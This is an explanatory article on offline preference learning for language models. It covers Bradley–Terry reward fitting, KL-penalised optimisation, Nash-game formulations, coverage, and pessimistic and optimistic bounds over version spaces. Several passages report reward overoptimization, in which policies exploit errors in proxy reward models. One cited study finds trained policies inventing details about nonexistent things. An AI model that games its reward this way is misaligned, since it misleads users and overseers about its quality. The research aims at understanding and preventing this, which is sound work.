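# Pessimistic and optimistic value estimates in offline preference learning

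## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons, and how it goes wrong

Offline preference learning means choosing how a system should behave from a fixed set of human comparisons, which the learner cannot add to. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the one a person preferred. The main application is training language models, where the learner has to find a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to each prompt.

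Many scoring rules can fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well and still disagree about responses that rarely appear in it. One option is to keep every rule that fits and compute the lowest and highest value each policy has under any of them. Ranking policies by their lowest value is called pessimism, and ranking them by their highest value is called optimism. Most of the theory for fixed data favours pessimism, because the ordinary method fails by overrating policies.

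Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, motivate the ban on new data with patients, students and users, because nobody has an accurate simulator of them and a learner that experiments on them can do harm. With language models, the obstacle is mostly the cost of judging new responses, since the model can always write more for almost nothing.

### From comparisons to a policy

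Write x for a prompt and a and b for two responses. Some policy, often the starting model itself, wrote the responses, and a person then labelled the pair. The usual way to turn n such labels into something a computer can maximize is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden number r(x, a), its reward, and that

Pr(a preferred to b, given x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

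The function σ is the sigmoid. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the difference is 1, and 95% if it is 3. Because the formula uses only this difference, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. We therefore cannot tell from comparisons whether a response is good in absolute terms, which is why many methods subtract the value of a fixed baseline policy.

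The learner then works in two steps. It first fits a reward model r̂ by maximum likelihood, meaning it picks the model in some class (usually the settings of a neural network) that makes the observed labels most probable. It does this by maximizing the sum of log σ(r̂(x, winner) − r̂(x, loser)) over all n comparisons. Each term is close to zero when the model gives the observed label a probability near one, and very negative when that probability is near zero.

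In the second step the learner looks for the policy π that maximizes

average of r̂(x, a) under π − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this step. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The weight 1/η sets the strength of the penalty, so a large η means a weak one. The problem has an exact solution:

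π(a|x) is proportional to π₀(a|x) · exp(η · r̂(x, a)).

The new policy is the old one with each response's probability multiplied up or down according to its fitted reward, exponentially.

### Overoptimization

That exponential can turn an error in the fitted model into a large change in the policy. Suppose that for some prompt the reference policy gives a bad response one time in a thousand, and that the fitted model overrates it by 8 points while scoring every other response at 0. With η = 1, the bad response gets weight 0.001 × e⁸, or about 3, while all other responses together get 0.999, so the new policy gives the bad response 75% of the time. Halving η reduces this to 5%. The data would probably not have exposed the error, because a hundred comparisons on that prompt, with two responses each, would have only an 18% chance of including the bad response.

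A fitted model is generally accurate on responses like those in the data, but optimization moves the policy away from them, especially towards responses the model scores too highly. This leads to overoptimization, in which the policy's score under the learned model rises while its quality under the true preference falls.

The standard measurement is an old one by now. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labels by letting a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the experimenters trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the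 KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

- d · (c₁ − c₂ · d) for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score;
- d · (c₁ − c₂ · log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants c₁ and c₂ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and data. The first curve peaks at d = c₁/(2c₂). It is better supported than most curve fits because Gao and colleagues chose its form from runs with N up to 1,000 and then checked it on a run with N up to 60,000. More comparisons gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance.

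Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to results from methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization), which train the policy on the comparisons in a single step. The curve had half the error of a quadratic fit when quality was measured by GPT-4's judgements instead of a gold score.

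Some errors in the fitted model do more damage than others. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a paper on reward models built from written rubrics, tested this by selectively corrupting a proxy's scores. When the proxy's ranking of the very best responses was reversed, the win rate looked acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapsed at a larger one. The paper concludes that overoptimization comes mainly from inaccuracy among high-reward responses, and that a model able to rank those correctly is good enough to train on. This is a problem when the dataset is fixed, because a mediocre starting model rarely produces excellent responses, so the comparisons provide the least information about them.

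More data would only partly fix overoptimization, according to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025). The paper treats overoptimization as distribution shift, a mismatch between the responses a reward model was trained on and those it later scores. A reward model of limited capacity cannot match human preference on every response. Maximum likelihood finds the best fit for the starting policy's responses, which is generally not the best fit for a later policy's, even with unlimited labels. The paper proposes refitting the reward model on the old comparisons, with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to generate. For a model of 1 billion parameters on a summarization task, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%.

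That gain is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it looks, because Ackermann and colleagues also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy at each round. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the complete method reached 71.7%. They also flattened the weights heavily to limit their variance. The argument still holds, and it separates the error caused by having too few comparisons from the error caused by using a class of models that does not contain the true one. The guarantees for pessimism mostly assume that the class does contain the true model.

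For the first problem there is now a fairly precise estimate of how much n comparisons can buy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a stylized world in which each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation s, and each prompt admits any given response with probability q. They prove that a policy within a KL budget K of an uninformed starting policy can gain at most

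s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2qn)}).

The ceiling depends on n because the comparisons contain at most 2n distinct responses, and the learner knows nothing about any others. The expected maximum of 2n independent normal draws grows only like the square root of log n. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log n, so it raises the ceiling by a factor of about 1.4. The practical advice is to let the budget K grow in step with log(qn), since a larger budget cannot raise the ceiling and risks overoptimization. Independence is a strange assumption for neural networks, which are valued for generalizing from one response to another, but the formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, with R² between 97% and 99%.

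Gold scores do not always fall sharply after they rise. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against Bradley–Terry reward models with a KL penalty, and scored the results with the average of two larger gold models. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score, but the gold score levelled off and hardly dropped. By the strict definition, this is a plateau on the way to overoptimization. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, based on a few single-seed runs with other penalty weights.

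Two of the reward models, one built on a Qwen base model and the other on a Llama base model, were trained on the same pool of comparisons and had the same accuracy on held-out pairs, 79.8%. When asked about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist, policies trained against the Qwen-based model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Policies trained against the Llama-based model did so in only 17% to 30% of cases, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Neither problem showed up in held-out accuracy. A learner that keeps only one fitted model inherits that model's errors, which is the basic reason to keep the whole version space, the set of all models that fit the data within a chosen slack.

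The KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but does not account for how uncertain the model is about the responses it moves towards, as Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*. A step towards a response that annotators have judged a hundred times is penalised as much as an equal step towards one that nobody has judged. A weak penalty therefore lets the policy exploit the model's errors, while strengthening it prevents improvements that the data support. Gao and colleagues had already found that in their setting the penalty acted like early stopping and did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings.

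### When no reward exists

So far a true reward has stood behind the labels. It need not exist. Imagine three equally large groups of annotators and three responses. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Every annotator is perfectly consistent. Drawing an annotator at random for each comparison gives these chances that the response in the row beats the one in the column:

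| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, a Bradley–Terry reward would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. When each pair is compared equally often, maximum likelihood gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison, and more data does not improve these predictions.

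Preferences of this kind are intransitive. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite evidence of intransitivity in human choice and expect it to be most pronounced when labels come from a mixed population, as in the example. They also trained two models from the same checkpoint on the same data: a Bradley–Terry reward model and a model that reads both responses side by side. The side-by-side model was more accurate on reasoning tasks (94.8% against 87.8% with the larger of two base models) and about as accurate elsewhere. This is a reason to use such models, but it is weak evidence about how common cycles are, since seeing both answers at once may make errors easier to spot.

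A preference function P(x, a, b) gives the chance that an annotator prefers a to b for prompt x. The only structural requirement is that P(x, a, b) = 1 − P(x, b, a). Every Bradley–Terry model defines a preference function, but some preference functions, including the one in the table above, can't be produced by any Bradley–Terry model.

Without a reward there is no single score to maximize, so the learner pits policies against each other. Two players each pick a policy, and the value of the match to the first player is

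J(π₁, π₂) = average of P(x, a, b) − (1/η) · KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) + (1/η) · KL(π₂ ‖ π₀),

with a drawn from π₁ and b from π₂. The first player wants J high and the second wants it low, and each pays for straying from the reference policy. A best response is the policy that does best against a given opponent. In the cycle, with the penalty switched off, the best response to always giving A is always giving C, which wins two times in three.

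A Nash policy is one that no opponent beats on average in this game. For the cycle, it gives each response a third of the time and wins exactly half its matches against any opponent. When the penalty applies, "beats" refers to J rather than the raw win rate, so an opponent further from the reference policy may win more than half of the comparisons and still not beat the Nash policy after penalties. The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique.

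The Nash gap measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium:

Nash gap(π₁, π₂) = (max over π of J(π, π₂)) − (min over π′ of J(π₁, π′)).

The gap is the total the two players could gain if each switched to a best response while the other's strategy stayed fixed. If both always give A, the first player could raise the value from 1/2 to 2/3 and the second could lower it to 1/3, so the gap is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The gap is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

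The learner knows the game's equilibrium value before seeing any data, which has no parallel in reward maximization. Swapping the players turns P into 1 − P and exchanges the two penalties, so J(π₁, π₂) = 1 − J(π₂, π₁). If v is the most the first player can guarantee, then by symmetry the second player can use the same policy to hold the first to 1 − v, and no lower. These two values are equal at equilibrium, so v = 1 − v and the value is 1/2. Symmetry also lets both players use the same Nash policy. If a learned policy falls short of 1/2 by ε against its best response, using it for both players gives a Nash gap of exactly 2ε.

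The game formulation does not by itself address overoptimization, because the learner still has to estimate P from the same n comparisons. Ye and colleagues warn that computing the Nash policy of the maximum-likelihood preference function leads to a policy that wins under that estimate but does badly under the true preferences.

### What it means for data to cover a policy

How badly the estimate can mislead depends on the distance between the data and the policies under evaluation. The coverage coefficient C puts a number on this. Take the maximum-likelihood function P̂ and any other candidate P in the class. For a pair of policies, define

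C(π₁, π₂) is the largest value, over all candidates P, of (average of P − P̂ under π₁ and π₂)² / (average of (P − P̂)² on the data distribution).

The numerator is the squared disagreement about the match of interest, and the denominator is the squared disagreement on the data. If two candidates have a root-mean-square difference of 0.01 on the data and C is 100, their predicted probabilities of who wins the match can differ by as much as 0.1. If C is 10,000, they can differ by 1, so the data don't constrain the prediction for that match at all.

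C depends on the class of models as well as on the data. Suppose the policies always produce one pair of responses, which makes up a thousandth of the data. If the class contains every conceivable preference function, some candidate differs from P̂ on that pair alone, and C is 1,000. C can be much smaller if the class links predictions for that pair to predictions for others, for instance through shared features of the text. The ratio of probabilities would be 1,000 in both cases, so bounding the ratio of errors is a weaker requirement.

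Definitions of the coefficient differ slightly between papers. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) compares every pair of candidates, takes the worst ratio at each prompt and pair of responses, and then averages over the policies' behaviour. Its coefficient is never smaller than the one above, so a bound on it is a stronger assumption.

Guarantees in this field assume that C is bounded for some set of policy pairs, and three such conditions recur:

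- Single-policy coverage requires the data to cover the target policy only, which in a game means the Nash policy playing against itself.
- Unilateral coverage requires the data to cover the Nash policy against every possible opponent, that is, the equilibrium and every deviation from it by one player.
- Uniform coverage requires the data to cover every pair of policies.

Single-policy coverage is often enough for reward maximization, but games need broader coverage. Single-policy and unilateral coverage are both defined in terms of a Nash policy that the learner does not yet know, so nobody can verify either directly from the data beforehand.

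## Building a set of plausible reward models and bounding a policy's value

Suppose annotators compared response A with response B a hundred times and preferred A in 70 cases. They compared response C only with A, twice, and preferred C both times. Because C won both comparisons, maximum likelihood gives it the highest reward the model class allows, so a learner that maximizes the fitted reward chooses C. But a model in which A is slightly better than C also fits these labels reasonably well. The version space contains both models, and the learner can use it to find lower and upper bounds on C's value.

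Gaps in the data can be much wider than this. A Microsoft research post describes a hypothetical medical dataset in which no pneumonia patient was treated by amputation. The data contradicts neither the hypothesis that amputation cures pneumonia nor the hypothesis that it doesn't, so both stay in the version space.

### Three ways to draw the boundary

The most direct way to decide which models fit well enough is to use the likelihood itself. Write L(r) for the probability that a reward model r gives to all n observed labels together. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep every r in the class with

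log L(r) ≥ log L(r̂) − ζ.

With a slack of ζ = 2, a model stays in the set if it makes the observed labels at most e² ≈ 7.4 times less probable than the fitted model does.

In the example, let p be the chance that A beats B and q the chance that C beats A. Suppose the class contains every model that puts the rewards of B and C within 10 points of A's. The fitted model then has p = 0.7 and q so close to 1 that the difference doesn't matter. Another model stays if

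70 · log(0.7/p) + 30 · log(0.3/(1 − p)) + 2 · log(1/q) ≤ 2.

The two pairs share a single allowance. If the first pair uses all of it, p can lie anywhere from 0.604 to 0.786. If the second pair uses all of it, q can fall to e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368. The range for q is wider because the second pair has only two comparisons, while the first has a hundred.

Ye and colleagues compare predictions instead of likelihoods. They keep every preference function P whose predictions on the data are close to those of the fitted function P̂:

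sum over the n comparisons of (P(xᵢ, aᵢ, bᵢ) − P̂(xᵢ, aᵢ, bᵢ))² ≤ β²/2.

This set is easier to analyse but cruder for probabilities near 0 or 1. In the example the condition becomes 100 · (p − 0.7)² + 2 · (1 − q)² ≤ β²/2. If the right-hand side is 2, q can fall to zero, so the set includes models in which C almost never beats A even though C won both times. The likelihood set excludes these models because log(1/q) grows without limit as q approaches zero.

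For linear rewards there is a third construction. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that r(x, a) = θ · φ(x, a), where φ(x, a) is a known list of d features and θ is a list of d weights to learn. For a language model, the features usually come from the pretrained network with its last layer removed. Let Σ be the average over the data of (φ(xᵢ, aᵢ) − φ(xᵢ, bᵢ))(φ(xᵢ, aᵢ) − φ(xᵢ, bᵢ))ᵀ. The version space is then

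(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ c · (d + log(1/δ))/n,

where δ is the accepted chance of failure and c depends on how large rewards can be.

The left-hand side is the mean squared difference between the reward gaps that θ and θ̂ predict for the compared pairs. The set is an ellipsoid around θ̂, narrow in directions where the compared responses often differ and long in directions where they rarely do. For example, if annotators never saw two responses that differed in politeness, only the assumed maximum size of θ limits the weight for politeness.

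### Why the true model is in the set

A version space is useful only if it contains the true model r*. For a finite class R of |R| models that includes r*, a short argument shows that the likelihood set does so with probability at least 1 − δ:

1. Fix any candidate r and consider the ratio L(r)/L(r*). Its average over all the labels that annotators might have given is exactly 1. To compute this average, one weights each possible set of labels by its true probability L(r*), which cancels the denominator. What remains is the sum of L(r) over all possible sets of labels, and probabilities sum to 1.
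2. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average 1 reaches |R|/δ or more with probability at most δ/|R|.
3. Adding up these probabilities for all |R| candidates gives at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate makes the labels more than |R|/δ times as probable as the true model does.

The last statement also applies to the fitted model, whichever candidate that is, so setting ζ = log(|R|/δ) puts r* in the set.

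The third step is necessary because the learner picks r̂ after seeing the labels, and a larger class offers more chances for a wrong model to fit them by luck. ζ grows only logarithmically with the size of the class, since the chance of a lucky fit falls exponentially as the required advantage in log-likelihood grows. With δ = 0.05, ζ is 9.9 for a class of a thousand models and 16.8 for a class of a million.

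Neural networks form an infinite class, so Zhan and colleagues replace |R| with a bracketing number. The bracketing number is roughly how many groups are needed to cover the class when all models in a group must make nearly the same predictions. For linear rewards with d weights, the logarithm of this number grows roughly in proportion to d.

The slack of 2 in the example is far smaller than this theorem requires. With ζ = 9.9, p could lie anywhere from 0.480 to 0.870, so 70 wins in 100 would not establish that A is better than B. Users of the method will probably have to tune ζ, and the guarantee does not cover values smaller than the theorem requires.

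All of this assumes that the class contains the true model. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the assumption by adding a multiple of the class's approximation error to the radius. Setting the radius then requires a value for that error, which is generally unknown.

### From likelihood to predicted preferences

The argument so far shows that the set is large enough. It also has to be small enough that its members make similar predictions, or the bounds would be useless. Proving this requires a link between a model's likelihood and the accuracy of its predictions.

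The link comes from repeating the argument with the square root of the likelihood ratio. For one comparison where the true probability is p* and a candidate predicts p, the average of the square root is

√(p · p*) + √((1 − p)(1 − p*)) ≤ 1 − (p − p*)²/2.

The average is 1 when the candidate is right and falls below 1 as its prediction moves away from the truth. Multiplying over n independent comparisons gives at most e^(−S/2), where S is the sum of squared differences between the candidate's predictions and the true probabilities. Applying Markov's inequality and adding up over the class as before shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

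S ≤ 2 · log(|R|/δ) + log L(r*) − log L(r).

A model that predicts badly must therefore have a much lower likelihood than the truth. For any model in the version space, the difference between the last two terms is at most ζ, because r* cannot have a higher likelihood than r̂. With ζ = log(|R|/δ), S is at most 3 · log(|R|/δ). With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, every model in the version space has a root-mean-square prediction error of at most 0.055 on the data. A million candidates would raise this bound only to 0.071.

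The same inequality shows that the squared-distance set contains the true reward model r*. For the fitted model r̂, log L(r*) − log L(r̂) is at most zero, so S is at most 2 · log(|P|/δ), where |P| is the number of preference functions in the class. The radius β²/2 should therefore be 2 · log(|P|/δ). Ye and colleagues use half of that because their proof drops a factor of ½ from the exponent at this step. Correcting this widens the set by a factor of √2 but does not change how its width depends on n or |P|.

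These bounds apply to the pairs in the dataset. Ye and colleagues extend them to new pairs from the same distribution with another concentration inequality, which bounds the mean squared error on new pairs by 2 · (S + log(|P|/δ))/n, where S is now the sum of squared differences between any candidate and P̂ on the data. The coverage coefficient accounts for pairs from a different distribution.

With a Bradley–Terry model, errors in probability must also be converted into errors in reward. The sigmoid is nearly flat far from zero, so a small error in probability can correspond to a large error in reward. For example, winning chances of 0.99 and 0.9999 differ by less than 0.01, but they correspond to reward differences of 4.6 and 9.2. Zhan and colleagues account for this by multiplying the error in predicted probability by κ, which is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the allowed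 range of reward differences. κ is about 5 if reward differences cannot exceed 1, about 150 if they can reach 5, and about 22,000 if they can reach 10.

Such a large κ exaggerates the uncertainty about pairs on which annotators are divided, since the sigmoid is steep there. In the example, the range of 0.604 to 0.786 for p becomes 0.42 to 1.30 for the reward of A minus the reward of B, even though the class allows differences up to 10. By contrast, C's two wins are consistent with either a 0.9 or a 0.9999 chance of beating A, and only the cap of 10 points limits how much better C might be.

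### Lower and upper values

The lowest and highest values of a policy π over the version space, called its lower and upper values, are

lower(π) = min over r of [average of r under π − average of r under the baseline policy],

upper(π) = max over r of [average of r under π − average of r under the baseline policy].

If the version space contains the true model, every policy's true value relative to the baseline lies between these two numbers. This holds for all policies at once, including one the learner selects after seeing the data, because the argument above does not depend on the policy. A KL penalty does not depend on r, so it stays outside the minimum and the maximum.

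Comparisons don't reveal a constant added to every reward, so without a baseline, every policy's lower value is minus infinity if the class permits arbitrary constants. Restricting rewards to a fixed range makes the lower values finite, but they then depend partly on the range's endpoints. Subtracting the reward of a baseline policy that answers the same prompts removes the constant. Preference functions don't need this correction, because P(x, a, b) already compares two responses. In a game, the lower value of a match is the smallest J(π₁, π₂) over all P in the version space, and the opponent takes the place of the baseline.

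With A as the baseline and ζ = 2, A's value is exactly 0. B's value lies between −1.30 and −0.42. C's lower value is log(0.368/0.632) ≈ −0.54, and its upper value is the cap of 10. A learner that has to choose one response chooses C under maximum likelihood or optimism, and A under pessimism.

Pessimism isn't obviously right here. Someone who started out considering every value of q equally likely would give C an 87.5% chance of being better than A after its two wins. The case for caution is stronger when there are many responses like C. Among a thousand responses exactly as good as A, about 250 would win both of two comparisons by luck, and a learner that maximizes the fitted reward tends to select such responses. A third straight win would be enough for pessimism to choose C over A, because q could then be no lower than e^(−2/3) ≈ 0.513, which would give C a lower value of 0.05.

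The choice of baseline can also change the result. The table gives each response's lower and upper values under three baselines, with ζ = 2.

| Baseline | A | B | C | Choice under pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.30 to −0.42 | −0.54 to 10 | A |
| B | 0.42 to 1.30 | 0 | 0.28 to 11.30 | A |
| C | −10 to 0.54 | −11.30 to −0.28 | 0 | C |

Under any single model, changing the baseline shifts the values of all policies by the same amount, so their order stays the same. But the shift differs between models, so a new baseline can change which model is worst for a policy. A pessimistic learner tends to choose the baseline unless there is evidence that something else is better. With C as the baseline, C's value is known to be 0 and A might be 10 points worse, so a pessimistic learner chooses C, even though annotators have hardly compared it with anything. An optimistic learner tends to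 move away from the baseline, and here it chooses A because A's value could be as high as 0.54.

A sensible baseline is therefore a policy that the data cover well. Zhan and colleagues recommend the policy that produced one side of the compared pairs. A similar baseline, which gives A, B and C in the same proportions as the data, leads to the choice of A, with a lower value of 0.11 against −0.13 for C. Microsoft describes the same subtraction in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner sees actual rewards and has no unknown constant to remove. The subtraction is a safeguard there, because the learner leaves the data-collecting policy only for one that does better under every hypothesis consistent with the data.

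### One worst model or many

Another way to be cautious is to subtract a penalty from the fitted value of each response, with a larger penalty where the data are thinner, and then average over the policy's responses. Ye and colleagues analyse a version for preference functions in which the penalty for a prompt and a pair of responses is β times

the largest value, over all P in the class, of |P − P̂| at that point / √(λ + sum over the data of (P − P̂)²),

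where λ is a constant equal to log(|P|/δ). The penalty is large if some candidate agrees with P̂ on the data but disagrees with it about the pair in question.

This pointwise approach in effect picks a separate worst model for each response. A bound over the whole set uses the same worst model for all of the policy's responses, so for a given version space it is at least as tight. Suppose a policy gives B half the time and C half the time, with A as the baseline. The pointwise bound is the average of −1.30 and −0.54, or −0.92. No single model in the version space gives both of these values, since B reaches −1.30 only if the first pair uses all the slack and C reaches −0.54 only if the second pair does. The worst single model for this policy gives B about −0.91 and C about −0.51, so the policy's lower value is −0.71.

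The difference can be much larger when one unknown affects many responses. Suppose the only uncertainty is whether people like long answers, and each extra paragraph changes the reward by the same unknown amount, between −1 and 1. A policy adds a paragraph to the baseline's answer on half of all prompts and removes one on the other half. These changes cancel whatever the amount is, so the policy's lower value is 0. A pointwise penalty gives −1 because it uses the worst case for each response separately, treating length as bad where the policy adds a paragraph and good where the policy removes one.

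For linear rewards, the two approaches have formulas that differ only in the order of operations. Let u(x) be the average feature vector of the policy's responses to prompt x minus that of the baseline's responses, and let ρ be the square root of the right-hand side in the ellipsoid's definition. If Σ is invertible, the lower value over the ellipsoid is

ū · θ̂ − ρ · √(ūᵀ Σ⁻¹ ū), where ū is the average of u(x) over prompts.

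The upper value has a plus sign instead of the minus. A pointwise rule computes the square root separately for each prompt and then averages, which can only increase the penalty. In *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, Li, Ma and Srebro (2022) express this rule by replacing the single unknown θ with a function θ(x), so human preferences in the worst case can differ for every prompt.

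Xie and colleagues originally developed whole-set bounds to avoid this excess caution in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where a policy takes many steps and the data record the reward at each one. Their method uses value functions, which predict the total future reward after taking an action in a given state, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. The correct value function for a policy satisfies the Bellman equation, meaning that its prediction equals the immediate reward plus γ times its average prediction for the next state. For each policy, Xie and colleagues keep the value functions that nearly satisfy this equation on the data and take the lowest prediction among them for the initial state. They then choose the policy for which this lowest prediction is highest. Because the equation links predictions for successive states, no function in the set can predict arbitrarily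 low values for every state at once.

Preference learning over single responses has the advantage of needing only one version space for all policies, because how well a reward model fits the comparisons does not depend on the policy. In Xie and colleagues' setting, the Bellman equation does depend on the policy, so each policy needs its own version space, and the radius in their theorem grows with the logarithm of both the number of policies and the number of value functions.

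Ye and colleagues point out that pointwise penalties are easier to approximate in practice, for instance by measuring the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. Pointwise penalties also remain valid if the mix of prompts changes. In the length example, the lower value of 0 depends on an even split between prompts where the policy adds a paragraph and prompts where it removes one. If users later send mostly prompts of the first kind, the policy could do worse than the baseline.

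The shape of the set can matter more than the choice between whole-set and pointwise bounds. Li and colleagues compare ellipsoids with boxes, which give each coordinate its own interval, for linear rewards that the learner observes directly. An ellipsoid must cover errors in all d directions together, so in their formulas it extends √d times as far along each axis as the box does. If a policy's value depends on only one of 100 coordinates, the ellipsoid's penalty is ten times the box's. In the simplest case, where each prompt-response pair has its own coordinate, the lower value over the box is the usual pointwise bound, and it can be much tighter than a whole-set bound over the ellipsoid. But the box's advantage depends on the coordinate system. Rotating the features leaves the ellipsoid's bounds unchanged but can change the box's penalty by a factor of up to √d, and Li and colleagues have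 no general rule for choosing the rotation.

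## Choosing the policy that does best under the worst plausible reward

When a true reward exists and the learner must choose one policy, the pessimistic rule selects the policy π̂ with the highest lower value, which is the policy's minimum value over the version space. The main argument for this max-min rule is that it works if the data cover one good policy, whereas maximizing the fitted reward is safe only if the data cover every policy that the optimization might choose. Finding π̂ exactly is hard in general, so practical methods train on losses that approximate the rule.

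### A loss that more data does not remove

Zhu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy, which always gives the best response under the fitted model, can fail no matter how large the dataset is. They construct a problem with one prompt, four possible responses and a linear reward. The greedy policy's expected loss, measured against the best response, is at least 0.1 for every dataset size n above 1. On the same problem, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

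A simpler case shows how such a loss can persist. Suppose responses B and D are both 1 point worse than A. Annotators compare A with D once and A with B in the other n − 1 comparisons. D wins its comparison with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. If it does, maximum likelihood gives D the highest reward the class allows, and the greedy learner chooses it. The expected loss is therefore at least about 0.27 points however large n is, because the extra comparisons are all between A and B.

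A pessimistic learner with A as its baseline avoids this mistake. After D's win, the version space with slack ζ includes models in which D beats A with probability as low as e^(−ζ). For ζ = 2 this probability is 0.135, so D's lower value is −1.85, while A's is 0. The learner rejects D for any slack above log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the theory requires larger slacks. It may still choose B by mistake when n is small, but this risk disappears as comparisons between A and B accumulate.

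Zhu and colleagues also simulated their four-response problem, with n from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions at each size. As n grew, the fitted weights became accurate about the compared pairs, but the greedy policy remained poor. The pessimistic policy's loss shrank towards zero, entirely because it used the same fitted weights differently.

### The proof in three terms

Write V(π) for the true average reward of π minus that of the baseline, and let T be the target policy, the one the learner hopes to match. The loss against T splits into three terms:

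V(T) − V(π̂) = [V(T) − lower(T)] + [lower(T) − lower(π̂)] + [lower(π̂) − V(π̂)].

- V(T) − lower(T) is the target's own estimation error, meaning the amount by which the worst plausible model underrates it.
- lower(T) − lower(π̂) cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest lower value of any policy.
- lower(π̂) − V(π̂) cannot be positive if the version space contains the true reward, because a minimum over a set is never above the value for any one member.

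The loss is therefore at most V(T) − lower(T). Suppose D wins its single comparison and really is 1 point better than A. For the policy that always gives D, the estimation error is 1 + 1.85 = 2.85. The difference in lower values is −1.85, and the last term is 0 because A is the baseline. The sum is 1, which is what the learner loses by choosing A.

Single-policy coverage is enough because the bound depends only on the error about T. The data can be uninformative about every other policy, since poor coverage of a policy only reduces its lower value and so can't lead the learner to choose a bad one.

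The same decomposition shows why the greedy policy can do badly. If fitted values replace lower values, the last term becomes the amount by which the fitted model overestimates the chosen policy's value. This error can be large unless the data cover that policy, and the learner tends to choose policies whose values are overestimated. Ruling out a large error in advance requires uniform coverage.

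With upper values, the first two terms cannot be positive, so the loss is at most upper(π̂) − V(π̂), which is again an error in the estimate for the chosen policy. A learner that can request new comparisons can tolerate this error because trying the policy produces the data that correct it, but a learner with a fixed dataset cannot collect those data.

### When the data do not cover the best policy

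The argument holds for all targets at once, because V(π̂) ≥ lower(π̂) ≥ lower(T) for every T. If the data do not cover the best policy, the chosen policy is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy the data do cover. Suppose the best policy is worth 5 points more than the baseline but has a lower bound of −1, while another policy is worth 3 points more than the baseline and has a lower bound of 2. The chosen policy is then worth at least 2, so the guarantee allows it to fall as much as 3 points short of the best one.

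The learner can compute lower(π̂) from the data, which gives a lower bound on the true value of its chosen policy. This bound is never negative, because the baseline's own lower value is 0. As Zhan and colleagues point out, a learner that uses the data-collecting policy as its baseline therefore chooses a policy at least as good, provided the version space contains the true reward. If the learner has to estimate the baseline's average reward from sampled responses, an error of order √(log(1/δ)/n) weakens this guarantee slightly. The three-term proof still holds with a KL penalty, since the penalty is the same under every reward model, but the guarantee then applies to penalised values.

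Caution about whole policies can favor a mixture of responses over the baseline, even when each response alone might be worse than the baseline. Suppose only two reward models remain in the version space. Under one, response D is 3 points better than the baseline and response E is 1 point worse, and under the other the numbers are reversed. Each response alone has a worst-case gain of −1. A policy that gives each half the time gains 1 point on average under both models, so the max-min rule chooses the mixture over the baseline.

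### How quickly the loss shrinks

For linear rewards with d features, the ellipsoid's formula for the lower value also bounds the target's estimation error. The target's lower value is at most ρ · √(ūᵀ Σ⁻¹ ū) below its fitted value, where ū is again the target's average features minus the baseline's, and its true value is at most the same distance above. Hence

V(T) − V(π̂) ≤ 2ρ · √(ūᵀ Σ⁻¹ ū), with ρ proportional to κ · √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

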